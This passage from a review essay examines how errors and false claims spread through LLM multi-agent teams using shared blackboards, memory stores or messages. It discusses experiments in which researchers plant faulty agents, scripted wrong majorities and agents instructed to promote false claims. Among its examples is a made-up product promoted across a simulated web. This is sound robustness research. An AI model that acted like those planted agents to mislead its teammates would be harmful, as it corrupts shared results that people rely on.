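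Their normal success rates also differed greatly. With GPT-5, MetaGPT solved 99 percent of its 164 tasks, while CAMEL solved only 38 percent of its 251, or about 95 tasks. The robustness score divides by these rates but doesn't account for luck, and each system attempted each task only once per condition. If CAMEL had a 75 percent chance of repeating each of its successes, its score would be about 75 percent even without a fault. MetaGPT, which solved nearly everything, would lose much less on a second attempt. Some of the gap could therefore come from inconsistent performance on a hard task.

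The systems also differed in their roles, tools and order of work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a general result by Ao and colleagues that if two architectures differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length, a gap in performance can't be attributed to coordination, because it may come from the extra information. Giving agents more to read is part of what a shared store does, so the result needs some care when applied to one. A fair test would still give both teams the same tasks, tools and source material, and change only what each agent can read.

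MetaGPT would be hard to assess even with that test, because its pool and pipeline have opposing effects. The study did not test MetaGPT's agents without the pool, or the pool without the pipeline.

### Changing only what agents can see

*DeALOG* (Chakraborty, Shekhar and colleagues, 2026), a later study, comes much closer to isolating the effect of the shared store. It tests a team of agents that answers questions from tables, text and images. Three agents extract evidence from these sources, a fourth drafts an answer and a fifth checks it. They communicate only through entries they add to a shared log. A simple program gives them turns in a fixed order without reading the question.

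The researchers damaged up to 30 percent of the evidence, deleting some items and making others false by changing numbers slightly or swapping table rows. They also damaged some entries already in the log.

In one test, the team stayed the same but the agents could no longer see the whole log. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on undamaged evidence, from 80.1 to 76.8 percent. With 30 percent of the evidence damaged, it fell by 8.5 points, from 67.4 to 58.9 percent.

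In one sample run, an agent took a wrong figure from a damaged table, but another agent had posted the correct figure from the text to the log. The checker noticed the contradiction, and the agent drafting the answer chose the correct figure. In another run, the only evidence was a chart with a wrong caption. No log entry contradicted the caption, so the team gave the wrong answer, and the log recorded the source of the error. The log can help when it receives independent evidence, as it would from the market agent's ranking in the revenue example.

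Chakraborty and colleagues also ran several other systems on the same questions with the same damage, which Jia and colleagues had not done.

| System | Accuracy, undamaged | Accuracy, 30% damaged | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeALOG | 78.0% | 73.0% | 6.4% |
| LbMAS | 74.0% | 60.5% | 18.2% |
| Blackboard-DS | 72.5% | 57.0% | 21.4% |
| Central planner | 73.0% | 55.0% | 24.7% |
| MetaGPT | 68.0% | 47.0% | 30.9% |

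Blackboard-DS is a blackboard system for data science, and the central planner is a single model call that plans and answers. MetaGPT lost the most despite its shared pool, which counts against the idea that such a pool is enough to make a team robust. However, this isn't a clean test of MetaGPT, because it was built to write software, while DeALOG was designed for these questions.

A further test suggests that control of the board also matters. The researchers added to DeALOG a language model that read the log each round and picked the next agent, much as the control unit in LbMAS does. The relative loss rose from 6.4 to 15.8 percent. Damaged entries can lead such a controller to pick the wrong agent, but they can't change a fixed order of turns. Hearsay-II's scheduler improved results by choosing what to work on next, but it had ratings and structured entries to go by.

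Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from removing the controller, not from shared memory. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own visibility test the same agents did worse when they could not see the whole log. The two tests used different sets of questions, so they can't show which factor matters more. Both tests also used small models, and neither replaced the log with a well-designed message-passing team.

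### Posting is not enough

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest control over sharing. Each group had four agents, two of which held complementary halves of an arithmetic problem and needed each other's results to finish. All four could use a store of named entries, but nobody told them that other agents existed.

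The researchers then made the store private to each agent and left the instructions and tools unchanged. With GPT-6 Astra and a shared store, both agents had found the answer in 49 of 50 groups in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another, but they did so in none of the groups with private stores. This was nearly inevitable, since the store was the only connection between the agents. The result shows that the information passed through the store, but not that a store works better than a message. The researchers also planted no faults in this experiment.

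Its more useful result is that agents can miss information that is still on the board. The instructions included a sentence telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that sentence, the number of groups in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both implementations. Every agent holding half of the problem had looked at the board at the start, when it was empty. Without the reminder, these agents hardly ever looked again, and they also posted their own results less often.

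Other models failed because they rarely posted anything. Gemini 3.7 Flash never solved the joint problem when the store started empty, but it succeeded in all 50 groups when the researchers put the missing values there in advance. Agents that know they are on a team would probably post and check more often, but a developer can't assume that they will do either without instructions.

Entries could also be lost when agents overwrote each other's work, as in the revenue example. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 nano agents stored results under names such as "calc" and "temp". They read values written by other agents 76 times, and in 61 of those cases the reader had written the original entry and another agent had overwritten it. None of these groups solved the joint problem.

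Rules for writing to the board can prevent such accidents. In *PatchBoard*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with a plain board and a board with structured entries. In PatchBoard, an ordinary program checks every proposed change before it reaches the board and rejects any that has the wrong format, breaks the rules for that part of the board or comes from an agent without permission. The researchers planted 200 faults of each type in each system and measured how often the bad content got through.

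| Planted fault | Plain board | Structured board | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed entry | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong place or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorized change | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

The checks stopped every planted fault that a program could recognize from an entry's form or author. False claims got through far more often, because a claim can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. If the filings agent is allowed to enter a revenue figure, the checks would accept either $4.2 billion or $420 million, regardless of which is correct.

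## Experiments with false information

Once a false claim has passed a blackboard's checks or arrived in a well-formed message, the team depends on another agent to notice the error. To find out how often agents do this, researchers have planted false claims in teams or made one agent unreliable.

### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems and measured how much the team's results suffered. They sorted the systems into three structures:

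- Linear teams pass work in one direction. The examples were MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, in which an analyst, a coder and a tester work in turn.
- Flat teams talk back and forth. The examples were CAMEL and SPP, in which one model plays between two and five characters.
- Hierarchical teams have an agent above the others. In MAD, a judge reads the arguments of two debaters. AgentVerse recruits agents for each task and has them work through several rounds.

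The four tasks were writing short programs, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. In some runs the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes. In others they left the agent unchanged and replaced about a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones.

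On average, performance fell by 5.5 percent in the hierarchical teams, 10.5 percent in the flat teams and 23.7 percent in the linear teams. The order was the same with both ways of introducing mistakes and with both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Those models are now several generations old, and the sizes of the losses are uncertain even for them. The paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for hierarchical teams under the two methods, which can't average to 5.5. The averages also may not be comparable, because Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming task, where faults did the most damage, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

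Huang and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that the agent at the top receives several answers to the same subtask, so it has a good chance of recovering from one agent's error. In MAD, the judge read both debaters' answers, and only one debater was faulty. In MetaGPT and Self-collaboration, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the tester that came next had no other version to compare it with. CAMEL had only two agents, so the non-faulty one could object to a faulty solution but had no alternative from a third agent.

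In all six systems, the agent that produced the final result was healthy, so the main comparison doesn't show what happens when the judge or supervisor is faulty. A small extra test on programming suggests that faults do more harm in agents higher in the hierarchy. CAMEL scored 29.3 percent when the agent writing the code was faulty and 25.3 percent when the agent giving it instructions was. MetaGPT scored 26.8 percent with a faulty engineer and 22.0 percent with a faulty product manager. Each gap amounts to about seven or eight programs out of 164.

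Planted errors sometimes improved the results. In one CAMEL run, the researchers added errors below an existing, less obvious mistake in the code. The other agent objected to the added lines, and the rewrite fixed all the errors. In three of the systems, making 60 percent of a message's lines wrong did less harm than making 40 percent wrong, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections. Most systems also handled broken syntax better than code that ran but did the wrong thing. A misread revenue figure is similarly hard to catch, because $4.2 billion is a plausible number in a company's accounts.

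Longer discussion did not make up for this. After the researchers planted errors in CAMEL, its conversations averaged 8.9 rounds when the final program was correct and 11.6 when it was wrong.

### One false claim in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues studied teams built in six frameworks. They gave one agent in each team a single false claim at the start, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, and followed it through the team.

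| Framework | Arrangement | Agents | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

In the chains, the claim advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, the share of agents holding the claim rose sharply once the hub had adopted it and passed it to the workers. In the mesh teams, every agent had adopted the claim within about three message steps, but that is only one turn each because these teams had three agents. The arrangement determined when each agent first read the claim but made little difference to whether the agent then adopted it.

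The two mesh teams most resemble a blackboard in this experiment, because all their agents read one shared conversation history. The false information still went uncorrected, even though the teams included reviewers and quality-assurance agents. However, this was a hard test, because an agent can't refute an outdated notice about a data source by reasoning alone, and the agent that introduced the notice had received it as an instruction.

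Where an error started mattered much more than how the agents were arranged. In both star frameworks, an error that started at the hub infected 100 percent of the team. An error that started with a worker infected 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI, because it could reach the other workers only if the hub accepted it.

These low figures may overstate how well the supervisors catch errors. One agent is a quarter of a four-agent team, so if the percentages are shares of agents, an average below 25 percent means that in many runs even the worker with the planted claim did not adopt it. A LangGraph supervisor chooses which worker to call, so some errors may have failed to spread only because the supervisor never called that worker.

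Xie and colleagues also argue that errors take more work to correct as a project proceeds. This is plausible because an early mistake spreads into the sources, assumptions, code outlines and test criteria that later steps build on, as the wrong revenue figure spread into a forecast and a draft paragraph in the earlier example. A late correction then conflicts with a set of documents that agree with one another.

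Their evidence for this is thin. They intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 and counted the rounds that the error had already contaminated, which came to 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 respectively. That count is almost bound to rise with time. They did not measure how much work the repair took or whether it succeeded, and the correction at step 4 went to a different role from the other two.

### Why hierarchies did so well and so badly

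Hierarchical teams lost the least performance in tests by Huang and colleagues. But when Zhou and colleagues introduced message faults, the hierarchical workflow completed only 3.2 percent of its tasks, slightly less than either of their other two workflows. Differences in which messages reach the agent at the top explain most of this discrepancy.

MAD and the hierarchy of Zhou and colleagues both have one agent at the top, but that agent has two sources in MAD and only one in the hierarchy. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and send their answers to a judge. In the hierarchy, one worker collects the evidence and sends it to a supervisor.

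If one debater's message to the judge were lost, the judge would still have the other debater's answer. If the lone worker in the other hierarchy sent false evidence, its supervisor might notice something odd but would have no second answer to compare it with. So each hierarchy would probably do about as well under the other study's faults as it did under its own.

The label "flat" is just as unhelpful. The flat workflow of Zhou and colleagues was by far their most robust because the deciding agent received the evidence by two routes. CAMEL is also flat, but only one of its agents wrote solutions. Protection against false information takes a second worker that has done the task itself, not just a second route for the same evidence. In the revenue example, that worker could be another agent reading the same accounts.

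Redundant workers don't help if the supervisor itself introduces the error, and the hub experiments show how much damage that can do. Huang and colleagues didn't test faulty judges. They also didn't test a hierarchy with a single worker, so redundancy is the most likely but unproven explanation for their ranking. This explanation fits MAD better than AgentVerse, where the faulty agent was a solver and a critic had the final say. Criticism over several rounds may partly explain the AgentVerse result.

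### False entries in a shared store

None of these studies directly compared a shared store with messages. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Each group had six agents that could send messages, keep private notes and search a simulated web to which they could add articles. One agent had instructions to promote a false claim, such as the existence of a fitness wristband that no company ever made. The other five could accept the claim, reject it or remain uncertain. The researchers tested 540 claims over ten rounds.

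With the small model Qwen3-8B, they switched the channels on and off:

| Channels available | Agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| Shared web only | 85.0% |
| Conversation only | 27.5% |
| Private memory only | 6.6% |
| All three | 84.4% |

A false claim was far more successful in the common store than in conversation, perhaps partly because of its form. Messages were limited to 30 words, whereas the articles ran to 200 or 300 words, and agents saw excerpts from them under the heading "Retrieved sources". A claim that seems to come from a reference work may be more convincing than the same claim from another agent in a conversation. Conversation also let the agents see one another's doubts. The experiment therefore compares a searchable library with a chat, which is close to the choice many developers face, but it doesn't isolate the effect of storing a claim in one place.

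The models varied widely, and larger ones were not consistently more resistant. The two Claude models and GPT-5.5 resisted best. Among the Qwen models, the 32-billion-parameter version accepted more of the false claims than the 8-billion-parameter one. With all channels on, the final acceptance rate ranged from 33.7 percent for Claude Opus 5 in one network to 96.0 percent for Qwen3-32B in another. Without messages or search results, none of the ten models had accepted more than 9.1 percent. For most models, acceptance rates differed little between a full mesh, a tree and two loosely connected communities. This is unsurprising, because every agent could search the same web and find the claim without hearing it from a neighbour. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, accepting 47.2 percent in the mesh and 33.7 percent in the two communities.

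In one run with GPT-5.5, an agent gave up a sensible objection after seeing the claim repeated. In the first round, it found one article about the wristband and two about other products, and answered that it was uncertain because it had no independent evidence. In the next round, its search returned three articles about the wristband, all written by members of the group and all repeating the claim. A neighbour had also accepted the claim. The agent then accepted it and wrote its own article. It had no new evidence, only more copies, and the store did not mark them as copies. With support links like those in Hearsay-II, the agent could have traced them all to one source.

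The false claims in this experiment were easy to accept because they concerned things that don't exist, which the background pages never mentioned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested what happens when the memory also contains a true entry. Six agents wrote to a shared memory for six rounds, and then a separate reader answered a question using only that memory. When the memory held one false entry on the question and no true one, the reader repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model, with Claude Opus 5 also in this range. The reader had a question to answer and no other source, so these figures measure its dependence on the shared memory rather than its gullibility.

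When a true entry accompanied the false one, the reader gave only the false value in 15 percent of 160 cases and both values in another 29 percent. The false value appeared in 60 percent of answers from Qwen3.5-9B but 16 percent of those from Claude Opus 5. When there were three or more false entries and one true one, the share of answers giving only the false value rose to 42 percent. All these cases came from scenarios in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so a true entry without such backing might help less.

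This is good evidence for keeping competing entries on the board, as Hearsay-II did. In a last-write-wins slot, the misread revenue would have replaced the correct figure, putting every reader in the situation where the error almost always prevails.

In these experiments, agents that read false entries and then wrote more of them contributed surprisingly little to the spread of errors. When Yu and colleagues stopped the five ordinary agents from publishing articles, acceptance fell only from 84.4 to 83.1 percent, because the promoter's own articles were enough to keep it high. Li and colleagues let every claim into the memory but stopped the agents from reading it. With Claude Opus 5, the agents then proposed about a quarter as many claims as before, but the number of false entries barely changed, from 28 to 27. Reading the memory had mostly led the agents to repeat claims. This repetition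 could still do damage under a rule that treats several mentions as confirmation.

### Yielding to a wrong majority

An agent that reads the whole board sees the other agents' conclusions as well as the evidence. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models resisted a group that was unanimously wrong. Each model first answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone. It then read a scripted discussion in which the other agents all supported the same wrong option with made-up evidence, and answered again.

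Every model gave up some of its correct answers. In the simplest version of the test, Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 15 percent of them, GPT-5 27 percent, GPT-4o 46 percent and Qwen3-32B 69 percent. The group's influence grew with its size, up to about seven members. In a version where the scripted agents played coordinated roles, the effect reversed in groups of nine or more, and the tested models made fewer errors than they had alone. The researchers' untested explanation is that so much coordinated agreement looked suspicious.

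*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of models that gave in to unanimous scripted peers, and reports that the activations still represented the models' original premise. This makes no difference to error coverage, because the team works with what an agent writes. But when five agents agree, several might have given a different answer if asked separately.

A developer can collect independent answers from several agents and take a vote. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, compared such a vote with a debate in which three agents saw one another's answers. They gave a misleading passage to none, one, two or all three of the agents, and to the same number of voters. They did not tell any agent to deceive the others.

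When one of the three agents had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than voting. On questions of moral judgement it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse with all three models. In a vote, the two agents that haven't read the passage outnumber the misinformed one, but in a debate that agent can persuade the others. When two or all three had read the passage, debate did better in most cases, by up to 24 points. A vote then usually gives the wrong answer, but in a debate one agent's correct answer can still influence the others. With Llama-3.3, however, debate did worse than voting on one of the three question sets.

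The misinformed agents influenced the group because they disagreed more often and because some of them spoke last, not because they were unusually persuasive. A healthy agent that disagreed with a misinformed one was no more likely to switch to its answer than to the answer of any other dissenting colleague. The group ended up with the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when that agent spoke last and at most 17 percent when it spoke first. This was partly automatic, because one of the two decision rules took the last speaker's answer as the group's.

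True information often spread better than false. On one set of commonsense questions, giving a helpful passage to one agent produced 48 to 81 percent of the benefit of giving it to all three, while a misleading passage given to one agent did only 25 to 28 percent of the damage it did when given to all three. This supports letting agents see one another's work, but debate did not make up for a misleading passage that all three agents had read. Those groups still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

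### Errors that outlast a task

A message is usually lost when the run ends, but many shared stores last longer. Halfway through some experiments, Yu and colleagues removed the agent that had been promoting the false claim. Its articles stayed on the web, and the other agents kept their notes. Five rounds later, acceptance of the claim was within 0.8 points of its earlier level for both models tested, at every level of plausibility. The researchers then set a new task to which the false claim was relevant, such as recommending three fitness bands. The nonexistent item from the claim appeared in 13 to 76 percent of the answers, depending on the model.

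The error outlasted its source and reached a task that nobody had linked to it, but it did not convince more agents over time. Errors held in private memory often faded. Xu and colleagues had a model summarize the misleading discussion and then answer the question again using only the summary. In the plain version of the test, the share of correct answers lost fell for 12 of the 13 models. It dropped from 27 to 3 percent for GPT-5 but rose from 62 to 85 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, so a summary can also entrench an error by leaving out the reasons to doubt it.

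Their version with scripted roles seems to show an even sharper drop for GPT-5, from 31.0 to 1.7 percent, but the 1.7 percent figure can't be right as it stands. GPT-5 answered 17.6 percent of the questions wrongly on its own. If it had then lost only 1.7 percent of its correct answers, its error rate would have risen to about 19 percent at most, but the paper reports 39.3 percent.

Stored work can also pass on habits that are not false claims. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) found that when a biased evaluator had favoured longer answers, the preference passed through stored records to later agents that used the same memory. This happened even when the records were condensed into memory perfectly, and with contamination as low as 20 percent. A bias towards authority did not spread in any of 15 runs. A fact-checker would not catch the preference for length, because each record could be accurate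 and still teach the next agent to write too much.

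## Benchmark comparisons of the architectures

In many comparisons of agent teams, researchers plant no faults. They give several teams the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and count how many tasks each team gets right. Because the agents make their own mistakes, the result can't be determined by which fault the researchers chose, as happened in some of the earlier experiments. However, a team's score reflects everything that helped or hurt it, not only how errors spread.

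### Volunteers instead of assignments

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tests a blackboard on questions whose answers lie in a large collection of files. The agents have to work out which files to use, from as many as 1,556.

Before the system receives a question, a language model sorts the files into groups by name, and a separate file agent studies each group. Another helper can search the web. A main agent then has up to ten steps to plan, reason, run code, ask for help or submit a final program. It asks for help by posting a request on a board, without addressing a specific helper. Each helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of eight helpers responded, and together they identified every file the question required.

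The main alternative was a team with the same kinds of helpers, but with the main agent acting as a controller that assigned tasks to them by name. The main agent therefore had to know which helper had the right files. If it guessed wrong, the helper that could have answered never received the question.

The table shows average scores over three benchmarks. KramaBench already required teams to find their own files. For DSBench and DA-Code, the researchers pooled the files from all the questions and dropped questions that needed no file or gave too few hints.

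| Model | Controller | Blackboard | Gain over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% | 19% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% | 14% |

Salemi and colleagues summarize these results as relative gains of 13 to 57 percent. The blackboard scored higher with all four models, but the 57 percent gain comes from the model that solved almost nothing with or without it. In absolute terms, the gains were 2 to 4.5 percentage points. The paper also reports a relative gain of 211 percent on the astronomy questions, which seems to be an error, since the score with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5 to 18.0 percent, a gain of 112 percent.

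The researchers credit the volunteering, because a file agent has more information about its own files than the main agent does. On average, the blackboard did find the right files more often. Its F1 score, which falls if a team misses relevant files or picks irrelevant ones, was 0.561, against 0.513 for the controller. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on KramaBench's wildfire questions the blackboard was worse at finding files (F1 of 0.495 against 0.576) and still answered more questions correctly (63 percent against 59).

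The blackboard also cost 1.8 times as much per question as the controller in a sample of 50 questions, because it used more tokens. When the researchers raised the main agent's limit from two actions to ten, its score improved, so extra computation can help on these tasks. A controller that sent every request to every helper would be a good further comparison, because it would receive the same range of answers without helpers having to volunteer.

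### A board that hides the answers

The helpers in this system all read the same requests, but they write their answers to a separate response board that only the main agent can see. Salemi and colleagues did this "to prevent cross-influence" between helpers.

The design therefore deliberately limits sharing. Questions go on the open board, but findings go to one agent, as in a hierarchical team. This is closer to the Contract Net, where a manager announces a task to all nodes, than to Hearsay-II, where specialists built on one another's hypotheses.

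In the revenue example, the main agent might post a request asking for the competitor's size. The filings agent answers $4.2 billion, and the market agent, if it volunteers, answers that the company ranks fifth. The wrong figure can't influence the market agent's answer, but the market agent also can't object to it, so only the main agent can notice the contradiction. If the main agent misses it and mentions $4.2 billion in its next request, every helper will read the error from the agent in charge.

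Hidden answers keep one helper from copying another, which makes agreement between them more meaningful, although copies of one model can still share mistakes.

In the published ablations, where researchers remove or change one part of a system, taking away the web-search helper lowered the score. Dividing the files into more groups generally raised it, as did grouping them by content instead of by name. The helpers couldn't read one another's answers in any of these tests, so the benefit of hiding the answers remains an assumption.

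In one of the paper's examples, a question required a particular protein score from one file of a medical dataset. The controller's team used a more general measure from another file and answered 74, while the blackboard team found the right file and correctly answered 60. The controller's program ran normally on the wrong data, so its failure was silent. The example shows an error in choosing a source, but doesn't show one agent passing a false belief to another.

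### A board that shares everything

Han and Zhang's LbMAS is much closer to a full blackboard, since its agents read everything on the public board. Its control unit chooses agents for each round by comparing the question and the board's contents with a short description of each agent. The candidates include the critic, the cleaner and other fixed roles, as well as experts that a language model generates for the question, such as a specialist in the relevant branch of mathematics. When the conflict-resolver finds a contradiction, it names the agents responsible, who discuss it privately and then each post a new message.

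Han and Zhang compared LbMAS with three teams whose agents debate or exchange messages, and with single models told to reason step by step. They used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| System | Average score | MATH score | Tokens used on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LbMAS | 81.7% | 72.8% | 4.7 million |
| ChatEval | 80.6% | 70.2% | 5.5 million |
| MultiPersona | 77.0% | 65.8% | 2.2 million |
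| Exchange-of-Thought | 72.4% | 60.4% | 8.3 million |
| One Qwen model | 80.1% | 76.4% | not reported |

LbMAS had the best average and used fewer tokens than two of the three rival teams. But it led ChatEval by only 1.1 points, and a single Qwen model beat it by 3.6 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

The mathematics result probably reflects the choice of models. Each agent in the teams ran on either Qwen or the weaker Llama, chosen at random. When Han and Zhang used Qwen for every agent, LbMAS scored 78.6 percent on MATH, slightly above Qwen alone. With only Llama, it scored 58.4 percent, below Llama's 62.2 percent alone. Changing the model affected the score much more than adding the board did.

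The study also included a majority vote, which averaged only 60.6 percent. This is weak evidence against voting because the voters were probably not reasoning step by step. On both mathematics benchmarks, the vote's score fell between the scores the two models got when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

When the control unit was removed in an ablation, each agent decided for itself whether to respond. Scores changed by about half a point or less on three benchmarks, but the team used roughly 3 to 4.5 times as many tokens. The control unit mainly reduced token use, whereas Hearsay-II's scheduler also improved accuracy.

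When the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, scores fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The largest drop amounts to eight questions out of 500. Even if deletion does help, no one can later use a deleted message to trace an error or recover a correct answer.

Han and Zhang did not test LbMAS without its critic or its conflict-resolver, the two roles most directly concerned with errors. They also left a comparison between the shared board and private memories to future work. Their scores therefore can't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of checking.

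They do report one result that bears on shared mistakes. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all the agents agreed on an answer for 89.8 percent of the questions, but the team was right on only 85.4 percent. The agents must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer for at least 4.4 percent of the questions, or about 50 of the 1,140, even if they were unanimous every time the team was right. A conflict-resolver can't correct those errors, because the agents don't disagree. The agents may all have had the same misconception from the start, so we would need to know what each one answered before reading the board to tell whether the board spread the error.

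### Changing only the channel

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared boards and messages more directly in *Silo-Bench*. They split the data for each task among 2 to 100 agents and asked every agent for the complete answer. A simple task was to find the largest number in the full dataset, and a harder one was to sort it.

The agents could communicate in one of three ways: addressing messages to individuals, broadcasting to everyone, or writing files to a shared file system. Agents had no assigned roles. All three methods used the same 30 tasks, three models and six team sizes, for a total of 1,620 runs.

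Shared files did worse than the alternatives in most cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 40 percent of the time with broadcasts and 32 percent with shared files. GPT-OSS-120B did best with individual messages, succeeding 20 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent with broadcasts. The best channel depended on the model, and making information available to everyone did not ensure success.

The agents seem to have had more trouble using what they read than finding it. Liu and colleagues counted how often agents read one another's files and found that about as much information moved through the files as through broadcasts. This counts against another possible explanation for the difference, which is that agents miss items in shared files. Every agent can see an item in either case, but a broadcast puts it in each agent's context, while an agent has to decide to open a file. Abrahamsson and colleagues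 found that agents often fail to look at a shared store again.

With all three channels, teams performed worse than a single agent that held all the data. Even teams of two GPT-OSS-120B agents performed 15 to 49 percent worse. On the hardest tasks, teams of 50 or more agents never succeeded.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather enough information but fail to combine it. They cite DeepSeek-V3.1, which earned 88 percent partial credit on the easiest tasks but succeeded on only 62 percent of them. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since answers close to the right one earn partial credit on these tasks. The scores also don't show whether an agent combined the data incorrectly itself or copied another agent's mistake.

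### The meaning of "17 times"

The most widely quoted figures on errors in agent teams come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Its April 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, an architecture and a benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks involved web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks.

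The researchers compared five architectures:

- A single agent.
- Independent agents, three of which work separately before the software merges their answers.
- A peer-to-peer team, in which three agents debate for three rounds.
- A centralized team, in which an orchestrator directs three workers and reviews what they return.
- A hybrid, which adds some direct messages between workers to the centralized design.

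None of the five architectures is a blackboard. Kim and colleagues exclude blackboards in a footnote because the classical ones assume structured messages instead of ordinary language. This is a weak reason, since the agents in LbMAS post ordinary language to their blackboard.

The paper gives each architecture an "error amplification" factor. In a January 2026 Google Research post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. They reported 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for the centralized team, and concluded that the orchestrator catches errors.

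Independent agents failed only slightly more often than a single agent, although that description would lead readers to expect a much larger difference. The table's error ratio is each architecture's average failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated from the published success rates.

| Architecture | Success rate | Error ratio | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
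| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peer-to-peer | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The first version of the paper defined amplification as this ratio of failure rates, which could not be as high as 17.2. A single agent failed 53.4 percent of the tasks, so a team that failed every one would have a ratio of only 1.87. The revision separates a task-level measure from a trace-level one. The task-level measure is the ratio of error rates, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level measure ranges from 4.4 to 17.2 and comes from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' execution traces, the records of what they wrote and did.

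The paper gives no formula for the trace-level measure, but a made-up example shows how two such measures can differ so widely. Suppose a single agent writes 100 market reports and gets 50 wrong, and the trace for each wrong report has one sentence that relies on the mistake. A team of three agents gets 59 of 100 reports wrong, and each agent writes five such sentences per wrong report. The task-level ratio is 59/50, or 1.18. The team's traces contain 59 × 3 × 5 = 885 faulty sentences and the single agent's contain 50, so the trace-level ratio is 17.7. The trace-level ratio is much higher because the team writes 15 faulty sentences for each wrong report, while the single agent writes one.

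A trace can also contain errors that the team later corrects. If a worker reports revenue of $4.2 billion and the orchestrator rejects it, the false figure still appears in the trace but doesn't harm the report. The table is consistent with this, since the peer-to-peer team had the second-highest amplification factor and the best success rate.

The figure for independent agents is especially easy to misread. These agents never communicate, so one can't adopt a mistake from another. They did badly partly because the software merged their answers without comparing them. Suppose each of three agents is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least one of the merged answers will be wrong 78 percent of the time. If each question has only two possible answers, a majority vote would be wrong 35 percent of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how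 independent agents perform when somebody compares their answers.

### Did amplification predict performance?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict a configuration's success from several properties at once. Amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), meaning chance alone would often produce an effect as large as the estimated one. Its effect also did not depend significantly on the number of tools a task required (p = 0.332).

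Architectures with high amplification did relatively worse on tasks that a single agent already handled well (p = 0.022), but this result was no longer significant after correction for testing 19 effects.

The regression is not good evidence that amplification is harmless either. The researchers gave each architecture a single value for each of five measures (amplification, turns, message density, repeated work and efficiency) and applied those values to every model and benchmark. Because the measures change only when the architecture does, five architectures are too few to separate their effects.

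The paper's breakdown of errors is more informative than its amplification factors. A single agent left out information it had already established in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases. This rate fell to 8.3 percent in the centralized team and 11.2 percent in the peer-to-peer team, but stayed at 24.1 percent among independent agents. Contradictions fell less sharply. They occurred in 12.3 to 18.7 percent of cases with a single agent and 9.1 percent with the centralized team. Communication seems to have helped more with lost information than with false information. It also introduced new failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 1.8 percent of cases in the centralized team and 12.4 percent in the more complicated hybrid.

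Results depended on the type of task much more than the average scores suggest. On financial analysis, the centralized team had a success rate 81 percent higher than the single agent's, because workers could research news, company filings and operations separately. On the Minecraft tasks, every team did worse than the single agent, and independent agents did 70 percent worse. Each crafting step changes the materials available for the next, so the work is hard to divide. The study's most reliable finding was that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45 percent.

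### What a higher score can show

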